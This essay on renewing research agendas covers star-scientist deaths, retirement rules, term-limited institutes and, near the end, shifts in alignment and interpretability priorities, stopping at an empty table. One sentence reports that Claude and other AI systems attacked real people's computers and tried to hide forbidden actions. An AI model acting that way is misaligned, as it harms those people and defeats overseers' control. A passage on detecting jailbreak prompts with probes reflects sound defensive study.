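*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) started from 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, roughly 5% of the academic workforce in their subjects. Scientists counted as elite if they had exceptional grants, citations or patents, belonged to a national academy, or had shown early promise, for example by winning a major prize. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and about 40% died suddenly.

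To define each star's subfields, the economists took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. They ran each paper through the related-articles search in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research. The search compares subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. It does not use citations or co-authorship, which matters because the study was designed to measure changes in both.

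Each search produced one subfield. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years and so had 12 subfields. One, built around a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, most of them small. By the year of the star's death, an average subfield contained about 76 papers.

The controls were subfields of stars who had not died. For each paper by a deceased star, the economists looked for papers in the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations and were by living stars of similar age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields around 5,809 living scientists.

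The economists then compared how the two groups changed after the death, using a model that in simplified form is

expected papers per year = exp(*β*₁ · After + *β*₂ · After · Died + controls).

"After" is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it. A control subfield uses the date of death of the star it is matched with. "Died" is 1 for subfields whose star died and 0 for control subfields. The regression also controls for the subfield's age, the calendar year and permanent differences between subfields. The effect of the death is *β*₂, which corresponds to a change of 100 · (e^*β*₂ − 1) percent.

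All increases in this study are relative to the control subfields. Output in both groups was usually falling by the time the star died, since small subfields tend to grow, peak and fade. If output fell from 10 papers a year to 8 in the controls but only to 8.7 in the subfields that lost a star, this would count as an increase of about 9%.

### Fewer papers by collaborators, more by others

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. Given the standard error, the second figure could be between about 2.5% and 15%. The overall increase was 5.2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, followed the same pattern, falling by about 23% for collaborators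 and rising by about 12% for others.

Both effects grew over the following years. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields had developed in parallel, which is good evidence that the deaths caused the difference. The economists could identify only American medical faculty and NIH grant holders, so they could have counted a former co-author who worked abroad or in industry as a non-collaborator. The same error affects the controls, so it is unlikely to have produced the result.

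The additional papers by non-collaborators were mostly influential ones. The economists sorted papers by how their long-run citations compared with those of all biomedical papers from the same year:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
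| Top 1% | +37.7% |

The changes in the lower three quarters are indistinguishable from zero. The increase in the top 1% is clear, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 61%. Some of these citations might have gone to the star's own new papers if the star had lived, so the table probably overstates how much the subfield benefited.

The new papers dealt with the subfield's central questions but drew on different sources. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite such work did not rise. The new papers also used more recent literature. They brought in new ideas, but the economists found no sign that they overturned accepted views in the subfield.

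Azoulay and colleagues were surprised to find that most of the growth in papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's rivals. These scientists were usually not beginners. They did not publish more in total than before, so their new work replaced papers they would otherwise have written on other subjects. Whether science as a whole gained therefore depends on the value of the papers they didn't write.

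### Subfields that stayed closed

Few of the stars had formal power to keep others out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited a journal. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, said in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) that scientists whose papers are rejected find it comforting to imagine an "evildoer behind the scenes". Newcomers' output rose by about 18% after the death of a star with above-median funding, but by only 1% after the death of one with less. Outsiders probably stayed away because they saw little point in competing with someone so dominant, rather than because the star blocked them.

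In some subfields, the star's death made little difference. For stars with above-median citations, the economists found that newcomers' output rose by about 22% where the existing papers were loosely related, but by only 7% where they clustered tightly around the same ideas. It rose by 14% where few of the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels and fell by about 7% where more of them did, although the latter estimate is very imprecise. Growth was also weaker where the subfield's authors mostly wrote papers with each other.

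These comparisons are less reliable than the main result. The timing of a death may be close to random, but tight-knit subfields differ from loose ones in many ways, and several of the differences in results could be due to chance. Still, the comparisons all suggest that removing one person matters less if a close group of colleagues stays in control. This fits the Max Planck cases, in which institutes changed subject most completely when few or no directors remained.

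### From an early death to a planned retirement

The age of the scientists is the biggest problem in applying these results to department closure. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect for those who died at an advanced age was small and imprecisely estimated. Max Planck directors retire in their mid- to late sixties, and only about a quarter of the stars died at 67 or later, so the evidence is weakest for the scientists most like retiring directors. Outsiders may start to enter a field when its leader is visibly near the end of a career, in which case much of the change that closure is supposed to allow would happen before the department closes.

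A planned retirement also gives a director time to prepare. The economists considered whether stars who knew they were dying might have chosen their intellectual heirs. Their main results held for both expected and sudden deaths, which is somewhat reassuring. But a healthy director with three years' notice can do far more than a dying scientist, and can stay active after retiring by advising colleagues, reviewing papers and perhaps leading an emeritus group. If a scientist's reputation keeps outsiders away, retirement alone may not bring them in.

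Former students are another source of continuity. A director who runs a department for two decades can place many of them in university chairs, where they may later judge grants and candidates in the same field. The stars who died also left students, but retiring directors can keep helping theirs for years, so this source of continuity could be much stronger after a retirement.

The study also measured whole subfields, wherever their authors worked, while closure affects one department. The newcomers in the study had their own laboratories and could apply for their own grants, but a newcomer to a Max Planck institute needs the Society to offer a post. Closing a department might change the institute greatly but have little effect on the field elsewhere, especially if the director's former students lead the field.

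The deaths renewed subfields by bringing more outsiders to the same central questions, which is different from leaving a subfield. An agenda needs such newcomers if it is entrenched because everyone uses one old method, but attracting more people is a mistake if the questions themselves are no longer worth funding. The study provides no evidence on whether an organisation finds a better subject after closing a department.

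Some differences between these cases and Max Planck departments strengthen the case for closure. American stars had little formal control over their subfields, yet their deaths still changed those subfields. A Max Planck director controls a department's whole budget and programme, so a departure frees much more. The Society can also recruit an outsider directly, without waiting for one to decide that the field is open. Planning a closure in advance should reduce how much work collaborators lose.

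It is uncertain how far this applies outside the life sciences. In fields that need very expensive equipment, the people who control access to it may favour insiders as successors. The study's nearest comparison is with subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, where the effects were of similar size but the sample was small.

The study is strong evidence that a leading scientist can keep outsiders away without meaning to, but much weaker evidence that closing a department when its director turns 67 brings them in. In the abstract of the 2018 version of their working paper, the economists wrote that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They dropped this from the published abstract and declined to draw policy conclusions, partly because a leader's control may help a young field build on shared methods. The hope of shaping a field may also encourage scientists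 to take risks early on.

### Whether mandatory retirement makes science newer

A more direct test would compare places with and without mandatory retirement. American universities could require professors to retire at 70 until 1994. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scientists that Haochuan Cui and three colleagues published in *Science* in May 2026. They found that the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year of the scientist's career, which is almost two years over a 22-year directorship. They also concluded that the end of mandatory retirement caused American scientists to cite older work than they otherwise would have.

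Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, give good reasons to doubt the conclusion about retirement. Cui's team compared American scientists with British ones, and the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. Citations had been getting older in both countries long before 1994. From 1995 to 2024, the average age of cited papers in a different database was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in the United Kingdom.

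Even without this dispute, the effect of the legal change would be hard to isolate. Blau and Weinberg (2017), in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, attributed most of the recent ageing of American scientists to the large baby-boom generation, and a smaller but significant part to the end of mandatory retirement.

Cui's team also found that older scientists produce less "disruptive" work. To measure this, they took the later papers that cite a given paper or the works in its reference list, and sorted them into three groups. If *a* papers cite only the paper itself, *b* cite both the paper and its references, and *c* cite only the references, the disruption index is

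*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

A high value is supposed to mean that the paper has replaced what came before. But a paper with only three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third also cites its references. Larrègue and Gingras found that, by the share of papers with a positive score, Iraq and Nigeria would be the most disruptive countries in the world. They also point out that Germany, France and Switzerland, which all require professors to retire, score no higher on the index than the United States. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the index, but it is not good evidence against mandatory retirement if the index measures the wrong thing.

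*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-tested the age pattern with other citation-based measures, and these also fell as scientists got older. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the original formula, but it could still arise because older and younger scientists have different citation habits.

### Scientists who keep changing topics

Whether senior scientists change topic matters more for department closure than whether they are disruptive. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, compared the keywords of each scientist's papers from one year to the next. The overlap rose with career age and then levelled off, so scientists seem to settle into familiar topics well before retirement. Fields with a larger share of scientists more than twenty years into their careers also took up new topics more slowly. The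 ageing tended to come before the slowdown, but this does not prove that it was the cause.

Scientists who moved to a new institution, took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors cited more recent work than those who did not. These scientists may already have been more open to new ideas, but the finding suggests that an organisation might be able to reduce entrenchment partway through a directorship.

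Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields. They found that the number of fields *F* in which a scientist has worked grows with the number of papers *N* roughly as

*F* ∝ *N*^*β*,

where a higher *β* means a broader career. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a *β* of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers increased his number of fields by about 65%. For the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with a *β* of 0.23, the increase was about 17%.

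Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the quarter with the highest *β* were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers late in their careers as the most specialised quarter were at the start, but they published less. This result relies on the disputed disruption index, and it doesn't independently confirm the work on ageing because Lingfei Wu co-wrote both studies. If the result holds, the Society could reduce entrenchment by appointing people who have already changed fields several times. Selection committees would have to accept shorter publication lists, which they might find difficult.

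The same study found that scientists tend to resemble their doctoral advisers in the breadth of their research. A specialised director may therefore pass on a narrow way of working as well as a topic, and closing the department does not undo this influence on students who have already left.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which studies researchers during the rise of deep learning, also lists difficulties in changing topic, including the time needed to retrain, the loss of status among old colleagues and uncertain recognition among new ones. Many scientists therefore make a bold change only when the evidence is clear or their current work has stalled. Max Planck directors can spare the time more easily than most, but they have a lot of status to lose.

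### Does secure funding keep researchers in one place?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, offers a partial test of whether secure money makes scientists stay with old topics. It supports selected scientists for renewable terms, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH reviews its grants more often, requires applicants to promise results in advance, and makes little allowance for failure at renewal. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI chose between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, including 393 winners of early-career prizes. They followed both groups until 2006.

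The study measured changes of topic by how often scientists began to use new keywords to describe their work. The HHMI scientists' research changed direction in ways that suggested the programme had led them to explore new lines of inquiry. If secure funding made people keep to their existing topics, one would expect the opposite.

Keywords are a rough measure, as the researchers acknowledged to MIT News. A new keyword can mean either a new question or a new technique for the old one. HHMI also selects its scientists carefully and may be good at spotting people who are about to try something new. The researchers adjusted for past achievements but could not fully adjust for what the selectors saw in a candidate.

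The study compares two systems with periodic review, one more patient than the other. HHMI scientists can lose their support at renewal, whereas a Max Planck director normally keeps the department after a poor review. The study also covers only the first eleven to thirteen years of support, a little over half of a typical directorship. It is fairly good evidence that patient funding does not stop scientists from changing their research agendas in the first decade, but the concern about directors is mainly about the second decade.

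### When a new subject counts as renewal

The sociologists Thomas Heinze and Richard Münch have studied how research organisations take up new knowledge. In *Intellektuelle Erneuerung der Forschung durch institutionellen Wandel* (Heinze and Münch 2012), they noted that earlier researchers had mostly studied which conditions, such as an organisation's age, size and leadership, produce new ideas. Their edited volume (Heinze and Münch 2016) also covers how new work spreads and becomes established, in existing communities and eventually as new academic fields.

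Heinze (2010) counts new knowledge as intellectual renewal only if it enters the lasting canon of a discipline or founds a new field, and does so outside the place where it began. By this standard, the Society's count of appointments that changed its research profile measures only attempts at renewal. The highly cited work by newcomers in the study of early deaths comes closer to meeting the standard, though a highly cited paper can also have no lasting influence.

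Heinze also describes research as a permanent tension between innovation and persistence. A new field needs some persistence, because it takes years to train students, develop methods and persuade universities to create posts. Closing a department after one directorship can end an old research agenda, but it can also end a young one before anyone else has taken it up. In that case, a successor from the same field might do more for renewal than one from an unrelated field.

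## Research institutes that use other time limits

A Max Planck department can last more than twenty years because its only firm time limit is the director's age. Other research organisations set limits in years, and some apply them to something other than the person in charge.

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental laboratory headquartered in Heidelberg, limits how long most of its group leaders can stay. The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder, is replacing its long-running research units with centres that last at most 14 years. HHMI's Janelia Research Campus, near Washington, planned to spend about 15 years on each research area, but in 2026 it decided to close both current areas early. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, normally appoints its programme directors for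 three years.

| Organisation | What ends | After how long | Who decides | Staff and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | A director's department | At retirement, often after 20 years or more | The age limit ends the directorship; the Senate decides on a successor | Permanent staff keep their contracts; the institute keeps the equipment |
| EMBL | A group leader's contract | Five years, extendable to nine | EMBL, after a review by its Scientific Advisory Committee | Shared facilities stay |
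| MRC units (being replaced) | A unit's funding | No fixed end; review every five years | MRC | Units can apply to become centres or move to other MRC grants |
| MRC centres | A centre's funding | Seven years, plus seven more after a review | MRC | Host universities employ the staff |
| Janelia | A research area | 15 years planned; closure announced after seven and four | Leaders of Janelia and HHMI | Rodent labs that must leave get about three years and $1 million each |
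| ARIA | A programme director's appointment | Three years, extendable to five | ARIA | The programme and its funded teams can continue under a successor |

If endings are spread evenly, about 5% of Max Planck departments close each year, while at least 11% of the EMBL group leaders under the nine-year limit leave, as do 20% to 33% of ARIA's programme directors.

### Nine years at EMBL

EMBL's group leaders are mostly scientists who had not led a group before. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, they start on a five-year contract, which can be extended to at most nine years in total if the Scientific Advisory Committee reviews them favourably. The committee also has to endorse each leader's appointment, so it is partly judging its own choice when it reviews them.

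Without outside grants, EMBL's budget supports a group of four or five people: the leader, a technician, about two doctoral students and a postdoc for one year. Many of the expensive instruments are in shared facilities for work such as electron microscopy and genomics. A successor from another part of biology can therefore start without taking over a laboratory built for someone else's programme. A poor choice of subject also costs EMBL much less than it would cost a Max Planck institute.

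The recruitment terms describe in some detail how EMBL equips a new group, but they include no rule for the group's staff and equipment when the leader leaves. This most obviously causes difficulty for doctoral students. If a doctorate takes four years, a leader who accepts a student after the fifth year has to expect that student to finish elsewhere or under someone else. The limit therefore begins to restrict new work about halfway through the leader's term.

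EMBL's rule probably does more to stop one person from dominating the laboratory than to end lines of research. A leader who leaves at 45 may have twenty years of work ahead and will usually take the research to the next job. EMBL can then hire someone in a new field or someone who does very similar work. A search committee picks the candidate and sends its recommendation to EMBL's Senior Scientist Committee, so scientists who stay longer presumably have a good deal of influence over that choice. In the study of early deaths, newcomers entered a subfield less often when the star who died left behind a close group of colleagues.

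### From long-running units to 14-year centres

The MRC's units had more in common with Max Planck institutes, because they combined long-term core funding with regular review. In 2023 the MRC was spending about 40% of its £548 million annual budget on institutes, units and centres, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists fear funding threat to ‘stellar’ MRC research units* (2023). A unit could receive up to about £10 million a year and faced a review every five years.

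The MRC's reason for setting an end date resembles the Max Planck Society's reason for leaving a field that universities have taken up. UKRI, the MRC's parent body, says on its page *MRC institutes, units and centres* that the need for a unit changes over time because universities may quickly adopt its approach if the research goes well.

The MRC reviewed its units and centres before changing the model. According to UKRI's *MRC to change approach to unit and centre funding*, the review found "enormous strengths" but recommended more agility, better integration and more collaboration with other funders. These recommendations are sensible reasons to reorganise, but weak evidence that the units had entrenched agendas.

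Under the new model, a centre receives funding for seven years and can get another seven after a successful review. The review takes place in year six, according to the University of Oxford's *MRC Centres of Research Excellence (CoREs)*. In the fourth annual call, UKRI's *MRC Centre of Research Excellence*, the MRC offers up to £21 million for the first seven years and expects to fund one or two centres a year. If every centre passed its review, the MRC would eventually have between 14 and 28 centres. Oxford may lead only one application in the round, so it must first choose among its own scientists.

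The maximum of £21 million works out at £3 million a year, 70% less than the largest units received. Times Higher Education reported in 2023 that senior scientists feared core budgets would fall by as much as 70%, and expected some units to then struggle to attract international researchers of the same quality. If a unit loses staff after the change, the cause may therefore be the smaller budget rather than the end date.

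In 2024 the British science minister, Lord Vallance, defended the change in *Letter from Lord Vallance to Lord Winston*. He argued that natural turnover would let the MRC keep reinvesting in new challenges, and that a seven-year cycle with a lighter mid-term review would leave scientists more time for research. Host universities will employ the staff on regular academic contracts and will presumably keep most of the equipment. Existing units can apply to become centres or move to other MRC grants, so their research can continue after the units end.

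The new model therefore combines a firm end date with less frequent review. A centre that goes wrong in its second year could continue for another four years before its main review, whereas a unit would have been reviewed after three more. Even a successful centre must stop, or find other funding, after 14 years.

The MRC also chose different subjects when it changed the time limit. The leader of the review wrote in *The MRC's new centre funding regime will maximise medical impact* (Times Higher Education) that the centres would reset the MRC's long-term strategy around the greatest medical challenges. The first two centres work on advanced treatments for diseases that doctors cannot yet treat. If the centres do more for patients than the units did, the choice of subjects could explain the difference as easily as the time limit.

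### Fifteen-year research areas at Janelia

Of these limits, Janelia's was aimed most directly at entrenched agendas. The campus opened in 2006 to study how circuits of neurons process information and to build better imaging methods. After twelve years, its founding director, Gerald Rubin, and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, acknowledged in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (Rubin and O'Shea, 2019) a slow drift towards maintaining successful programmes and away from risk and collaboration.

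They introduced scheduled turnover to counter the drift. They argued that nobody can predict when Janelia's work in an area will stop being worthwhile, or even recognise when it has. If an area has gone well after 15 years, other funders and universities should be ready to take it up. If the main obstacles remain, Janelia should perhaps admit defeat. Janelia moves on in either case, so nobody has to settle whether the area has failed.

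Rubin and O'Shea based the 15-year figure on the progress of the two original areas over 12 years, which is limited evidence. They planned to have three areas and replace one every five years, so that one would always be new. Tool-building and theory have no end date and, according to Johns Hopkins' *Janelia Research Campus*, adapt to new needs instead of turning over on a schedule.

Individual scientists have shorter limits. A group leader can stay for up to ten years, with a review after five, according to Janelia's page for applicants. No HHMI job is permanent, so Janelia can close an area without having to reassign permanent staff. Under the 2019 plan, group leaders could compete to take HHMI funding with them to a university. Rubin and O'Shea wanted to judge whether a scientist is good separately from whether Janelia should stay in that scientist's field. The Max Planck Society can seldom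 separate these judgments before a director retires.

Neither of the research areas that Janelia started under this model will last 15 years. Janelia's *About Us* dates the model to 2017 and lists the two areas as mechanistic cognitive neuroscience, which began in 2019, and 4D cellular physiology, the study of how cells work together in organs, which began in 2022. In June 2026 The Transmitter's *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* reported that Janelia would close both to make room for research on *Danionella*, a fish that stays transparent as an adult, which should let scientists watch its whole brain at work. Janelia will also develop an AI tool to help design experiments and interpret the data.

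Rubin told The Transmitter that the scientists in both areas were first-rate, but that their work no longer met Janelia's standard of doing what would not happen elsewhere. Janelia's leaders therefore made the kind of judgement that the 2019 paper had described as almost impossible to make in time. They may have been right. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford agreed that neuroscience relies too heavily on mice, though he has a stake in the matter because he works with the fish *Danionella*. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington objected to spending so much on a niche topic of uncertain value when research money is scarce.

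The closures show that a fixed period can set a maximum without guaranteeing that a research area will run for the full term. If Janelia had kept to its schedule, the two areas would have run until about 2034 and 2037, but its leaders had the authority to close them much sooner. The 15-year limit did not affect when they closed.

### ARIA and the changes to Safeguarded AI

ARIA pays outside teams to do research. A programme director sets the goals, chooses the teams and can redirect their work. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* describes three-year appointments for directors, with a possible two-year extension, a model it takes from American research agencies such as DARPA. ARIA argues that a short term makes directors more decisive and forces them to drop projects that aren't working. When a director leaves, a successor can take over the programme and its contracts, so the time limit doesn't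 require the programme to close.

Safeguarded AI shows how quickly a programme can change under this system. David "davidad" Dalrymple launched it with a budget of £59 million. His successor, Nora Ammann, recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that the most advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work. The programme would build tools for describing a system mathematically and proving that an AI's output meets specified requirements. It would also develop specialised AI to use these tools, and test the results in computer-controlled physical systems.

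In June 2025 ARIA invited bids to found a new organisation that would research the specialised AI. According to ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025), the winner would receive £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, and run the research from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA had cancelled the competition by late November.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had exceeded expectations. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of what the new organisation was meant to develop. He already expected to reject all the applicants, but it had not occurred to him that he could stop the competition so close to the deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping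 at once, and the chief executive agreed.

The programme then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. The tools remained the core of the programme, with a wider purpose. ARIA published the revised thesis in May 2026 and is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

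ARIA treated teams that already had funding much more gently than those still applying. Projects in the first round of physical applications continued to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them. The contracts for building the tools did not change. ARIA could easily cancel the £18 million grant because nobody had received it yet. A few months later, cancelling it would have meant closing a new organisation with its own staff.

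The change of director was much less of a break. Dalrymple handed over after almost three years but stayed on as a technical adviser. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, and had taken part in the conversation that led to the cancellation. The same people had already changed the programme's aims before the handover, although replacing a director with a close colleague in this way would look like continuity at a Max Planck institute. The fixed term may have made Dalrymple more willing to cut a large part of his own plan, as ARIA's argument implies, but he gave a different reason for the cut.

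### Costs for the people who have to leave

The strongest objections come from Janelia. Six to eight rodent labs have to close, while others could change their focus to fit the new projects. A group leader who must leave told The Transmitter that four or five years had been enough to set up the experiments but not to publish the results. Janelia doesn't let group leaders take outside grants, so this person will have to compete for university jobs without early-career funding or a long list of publications. The group leader spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

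Janelia offers about three years to finish and an extra $1 million for each lab, which should save many of the experiments under way. But these scientists spent the early years of their careers on slow, risky work because Janelia had told them to, and the help can't restore those years. Another scientist said that HHMI could no longer be trusted because it might change its mind at any time.

That loss of trust could make it harder to recruit for the next project. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists working on *Danionella* to rise from about 10 to 100 or more. O'Shea said she would be ecstatic to understand one complex behaviour of the fish in ten years. Young scientists who join now have to consider whether the project will last that long. Careful ones may choose experiments that produce papers within three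 years, which would bring back the cautious habits Janelia wanted to avoid.

Time limits can also influence what researchers choose to study, well before anyone has to leave. The MRC asks for proposals that could transform their field within 14 years, according to UKRI's *MRC Centres of Research Excellence*. That is a long time for most medical research, but slower work could struggle to qualify. At EMBL the pressure probably comes much earlier, because leaders need results for the review that decides whether they can stay beyond five years.

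The loss of expertise is harder to judge. When a group leader moves to a university, the organisation loses their knowledge but the field keeps it. More is lost when the knowledge is spread across a team, because the members may end up in different places. Janelia partly limits this loss by employing many long-term staff scientists and keeping its tool-building outside the 15-year schedule. ARIA has kept some expertise by retaining Dalrymple as an adviser.

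### Evidence on the effects

There is little evidence that these limits improve research, and most of it comes from the organisations that set them. EMBL cites its high international rankings and its scientists' success with outside grants, which provide about 20% of its income. But careful selection and excellent facilities could explain these results as easily as the nine-year limit could.

Rubin and O'Shea offered more specific evidence for Janelia. By 2019, 1,500 laboratories had received its genetic tools for fruit flies, and more than 900 laboratories had received its fluorescent dyes. They were confident that Janelia had done work that nobody else would have done in the same period. But these results came from the first twelve years, when research areas had no fixed end, so they are evidence for small groups with secure funding and good technical support.

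Rubin and O'Shea also noted that in 2001, instead of founding Janelia, HHMI could have used the money to increase its number of university investigators from 300 to 360. Comparing Janelia with what 60 more investigators would probably have produced would be a fair test of the campus as a whole, though not of the 15-year limit. Rubin and O'Shea expected that it would take another decade to see how important Janelia's tools were, and that the comparison would be difficult even then.

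The newer arrangements have had little time to produce results. The MRC began funding its new centres in 2024, so the first year-six reviews are due around 2030, and no centre will reach the 14-year limit before 2038. Safeguarded AI's new cybersecurity projects are also too recent to show whether the programme's new aims are better than its old ones, and the speed of the change is a good sign only if they are.

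The comparison shows that strong scientists will accept jobs with an end date if the conditions are good. Some gave up tenure to join Janelia. Change can also happen faster than at a Max Planck institute. In the two fastest cases, Janelia and Safeguarded AI, leaders made changes before any time limit required them to. Like the Max Planck institutes that changed subject, these two cases do not show how common such changes are.

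EMBL in Heidelberg and the Max Planck Society's biology institutes would make a closer comparison. They do similar research in the same country with a large share of core funding, but EMBL's group leaders leave at least twice as often as Max Planck directors. Counting successions at both would show whether EMBL also changes fields more often. The difference in seniority would still complicate the result, because appointing a group leader with four or five people is a much smaller risk than appointing a director.

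## Applying closure and review to alignment research

Nearly all the evidence on department closure and outside review comes from other fields, so applying it to alignment research is an inference. The strength of that inference depends first on how quickly alignment priorities change. A department built to last 22 years is a poor fit if a good agenda lasts only a year or two, though the mismatch is much smaller if it lasts a decade.

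### How long alignment priorities have lasted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment, and had prioritised technical research since about 2013. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise public communication and policy instead. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI research for a long while. In December MIRI (2024) added that it still supported some alignment research. Its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, became chief executive at the time of the change.

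Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, changed course much faster. Its mechanistic interpretability team studies how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. In spring 2024 Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and to study their basic science. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally matching a concept people recognise. In March 2025 the team gave this research lower priority.

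Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect users who ask a model for something harmful. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and tried them on another, which included unfamiliar tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. A linear probe, a much simpler detector that looks for one direction in the model's activity, was almost perfect on the new prompts. Detectors that used about 20 autoencoder features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team said this result would not have been enough on its own, but other groups had reported similar failures, and most of the successes came from rather contrived settings.

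Sparse autoencoders had been the team's main priority for about a year. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving a score without knowing whether it mattered. That same month, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a wider change, in which the team would stop aiming for near-complete understanding of neural networks and instead work directly on specific safety problems.

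Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) had described its interpretability team's work as laying a foundation. The first task was to deal with superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still saw a chance to understand the inner workings of AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

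Lindsey's main reason is that the need has become urgent. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what the models write.

| Group | Earlier priority | How long it lasted | Change announced | Main reason |
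|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Technical alignment research | About 11 years | January 2024 | Progress was too slow |
| Google DeepMind interpretability team | Sparse autoencoders | About a year | March 2025 | Simpler methods did better |
| Anthropic interpretability team | Full understanding of neural networks | Four to five years, counting from 2021 | December 2026 | Urgent need for tools that work on current models |

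Priorities can change within a year or two, but in these cases only a method changed that fast. The two broader agendas lasted much longer. Three groups are also a small sample, and a biased one, because a group that never changes direction has nothing to announce. One reader thanked Nanda for writing *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, saying that most people change direction quietly.

None of the three groups needed a retirement or an outside board to change. The DeepMind team hardly needed new people either. Six of the eight people who wrote the March 2025 post, including Smith and Nanda, also signed the December one. This weakens the case for closure, since the same researchers dropped their own method within about a year. The reader who thanked Nanda is a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, and also complained that one approach had dominated for years although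 its failure was foreseeable. This reader had left interpretability out of a list of safety problems as early as 2021, so the complaint was probably not just hindsight.

### Questions that outlast methods

The purpose of interpretability research has changed much less than its methods. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a founding paper from 2021 on the hope of explaining existing safety problems, finding new ones and perhaps anticipating those of future models. Anthropic still describes its team's work as understanding how models think and why they behave as they do. When Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders, they still called interpreting the concepts inside a language model a crucial problem.

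An institute would therefore do better to appoint a director to work on a question than on a method. A department for sparse autoencoders opened in early 2024 would have lost much of its rationale before its first three-year review, while a department for finding out what a model is really trying to do would have had more work in 2026 than when it opened.

Almost any work can fit under a broad question, so it is hard to say that the department has failed. The director would have to add narrower tests for each method.

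A 22-year directorship could span nearly five agendas as long as Anthropic's was, or two as long as MIRI's, so waiting for a director to retire is too slow a check in this field. Review every three years is more likely to catch long agendas than short ones. A priority that lasts one year has only a one-in-three chance of a visit during that year. An agenda that lasts four and a half years would get at least one visit and often two, which is enough for a board to notice it.

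Frequent visits also help only when there are informative results to review. A board visiting the DeepMind team in mid-2024 would have found rising scores and an optimistic team. The team had not yet run the tests that later changed its mind, and a board could have helped most by asking for them sooner.

### Four departments on two timetables

Suppose a funder founds an alignment institute with four departments. One studies the inner workings of models, one monitors AI systems in use, one studies how training shapes a model's aims, and one works on theory. On Max Planck timing, each director serves for 22 years and a board visits every three years. On a faster timetable, each director serves for seven years and reviewers visit every year. In both cases the closures are evenly spaced, and a successor starts as soon as a department closes.

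| | Max Planck timing | Faster timetable |
|---|---|---|
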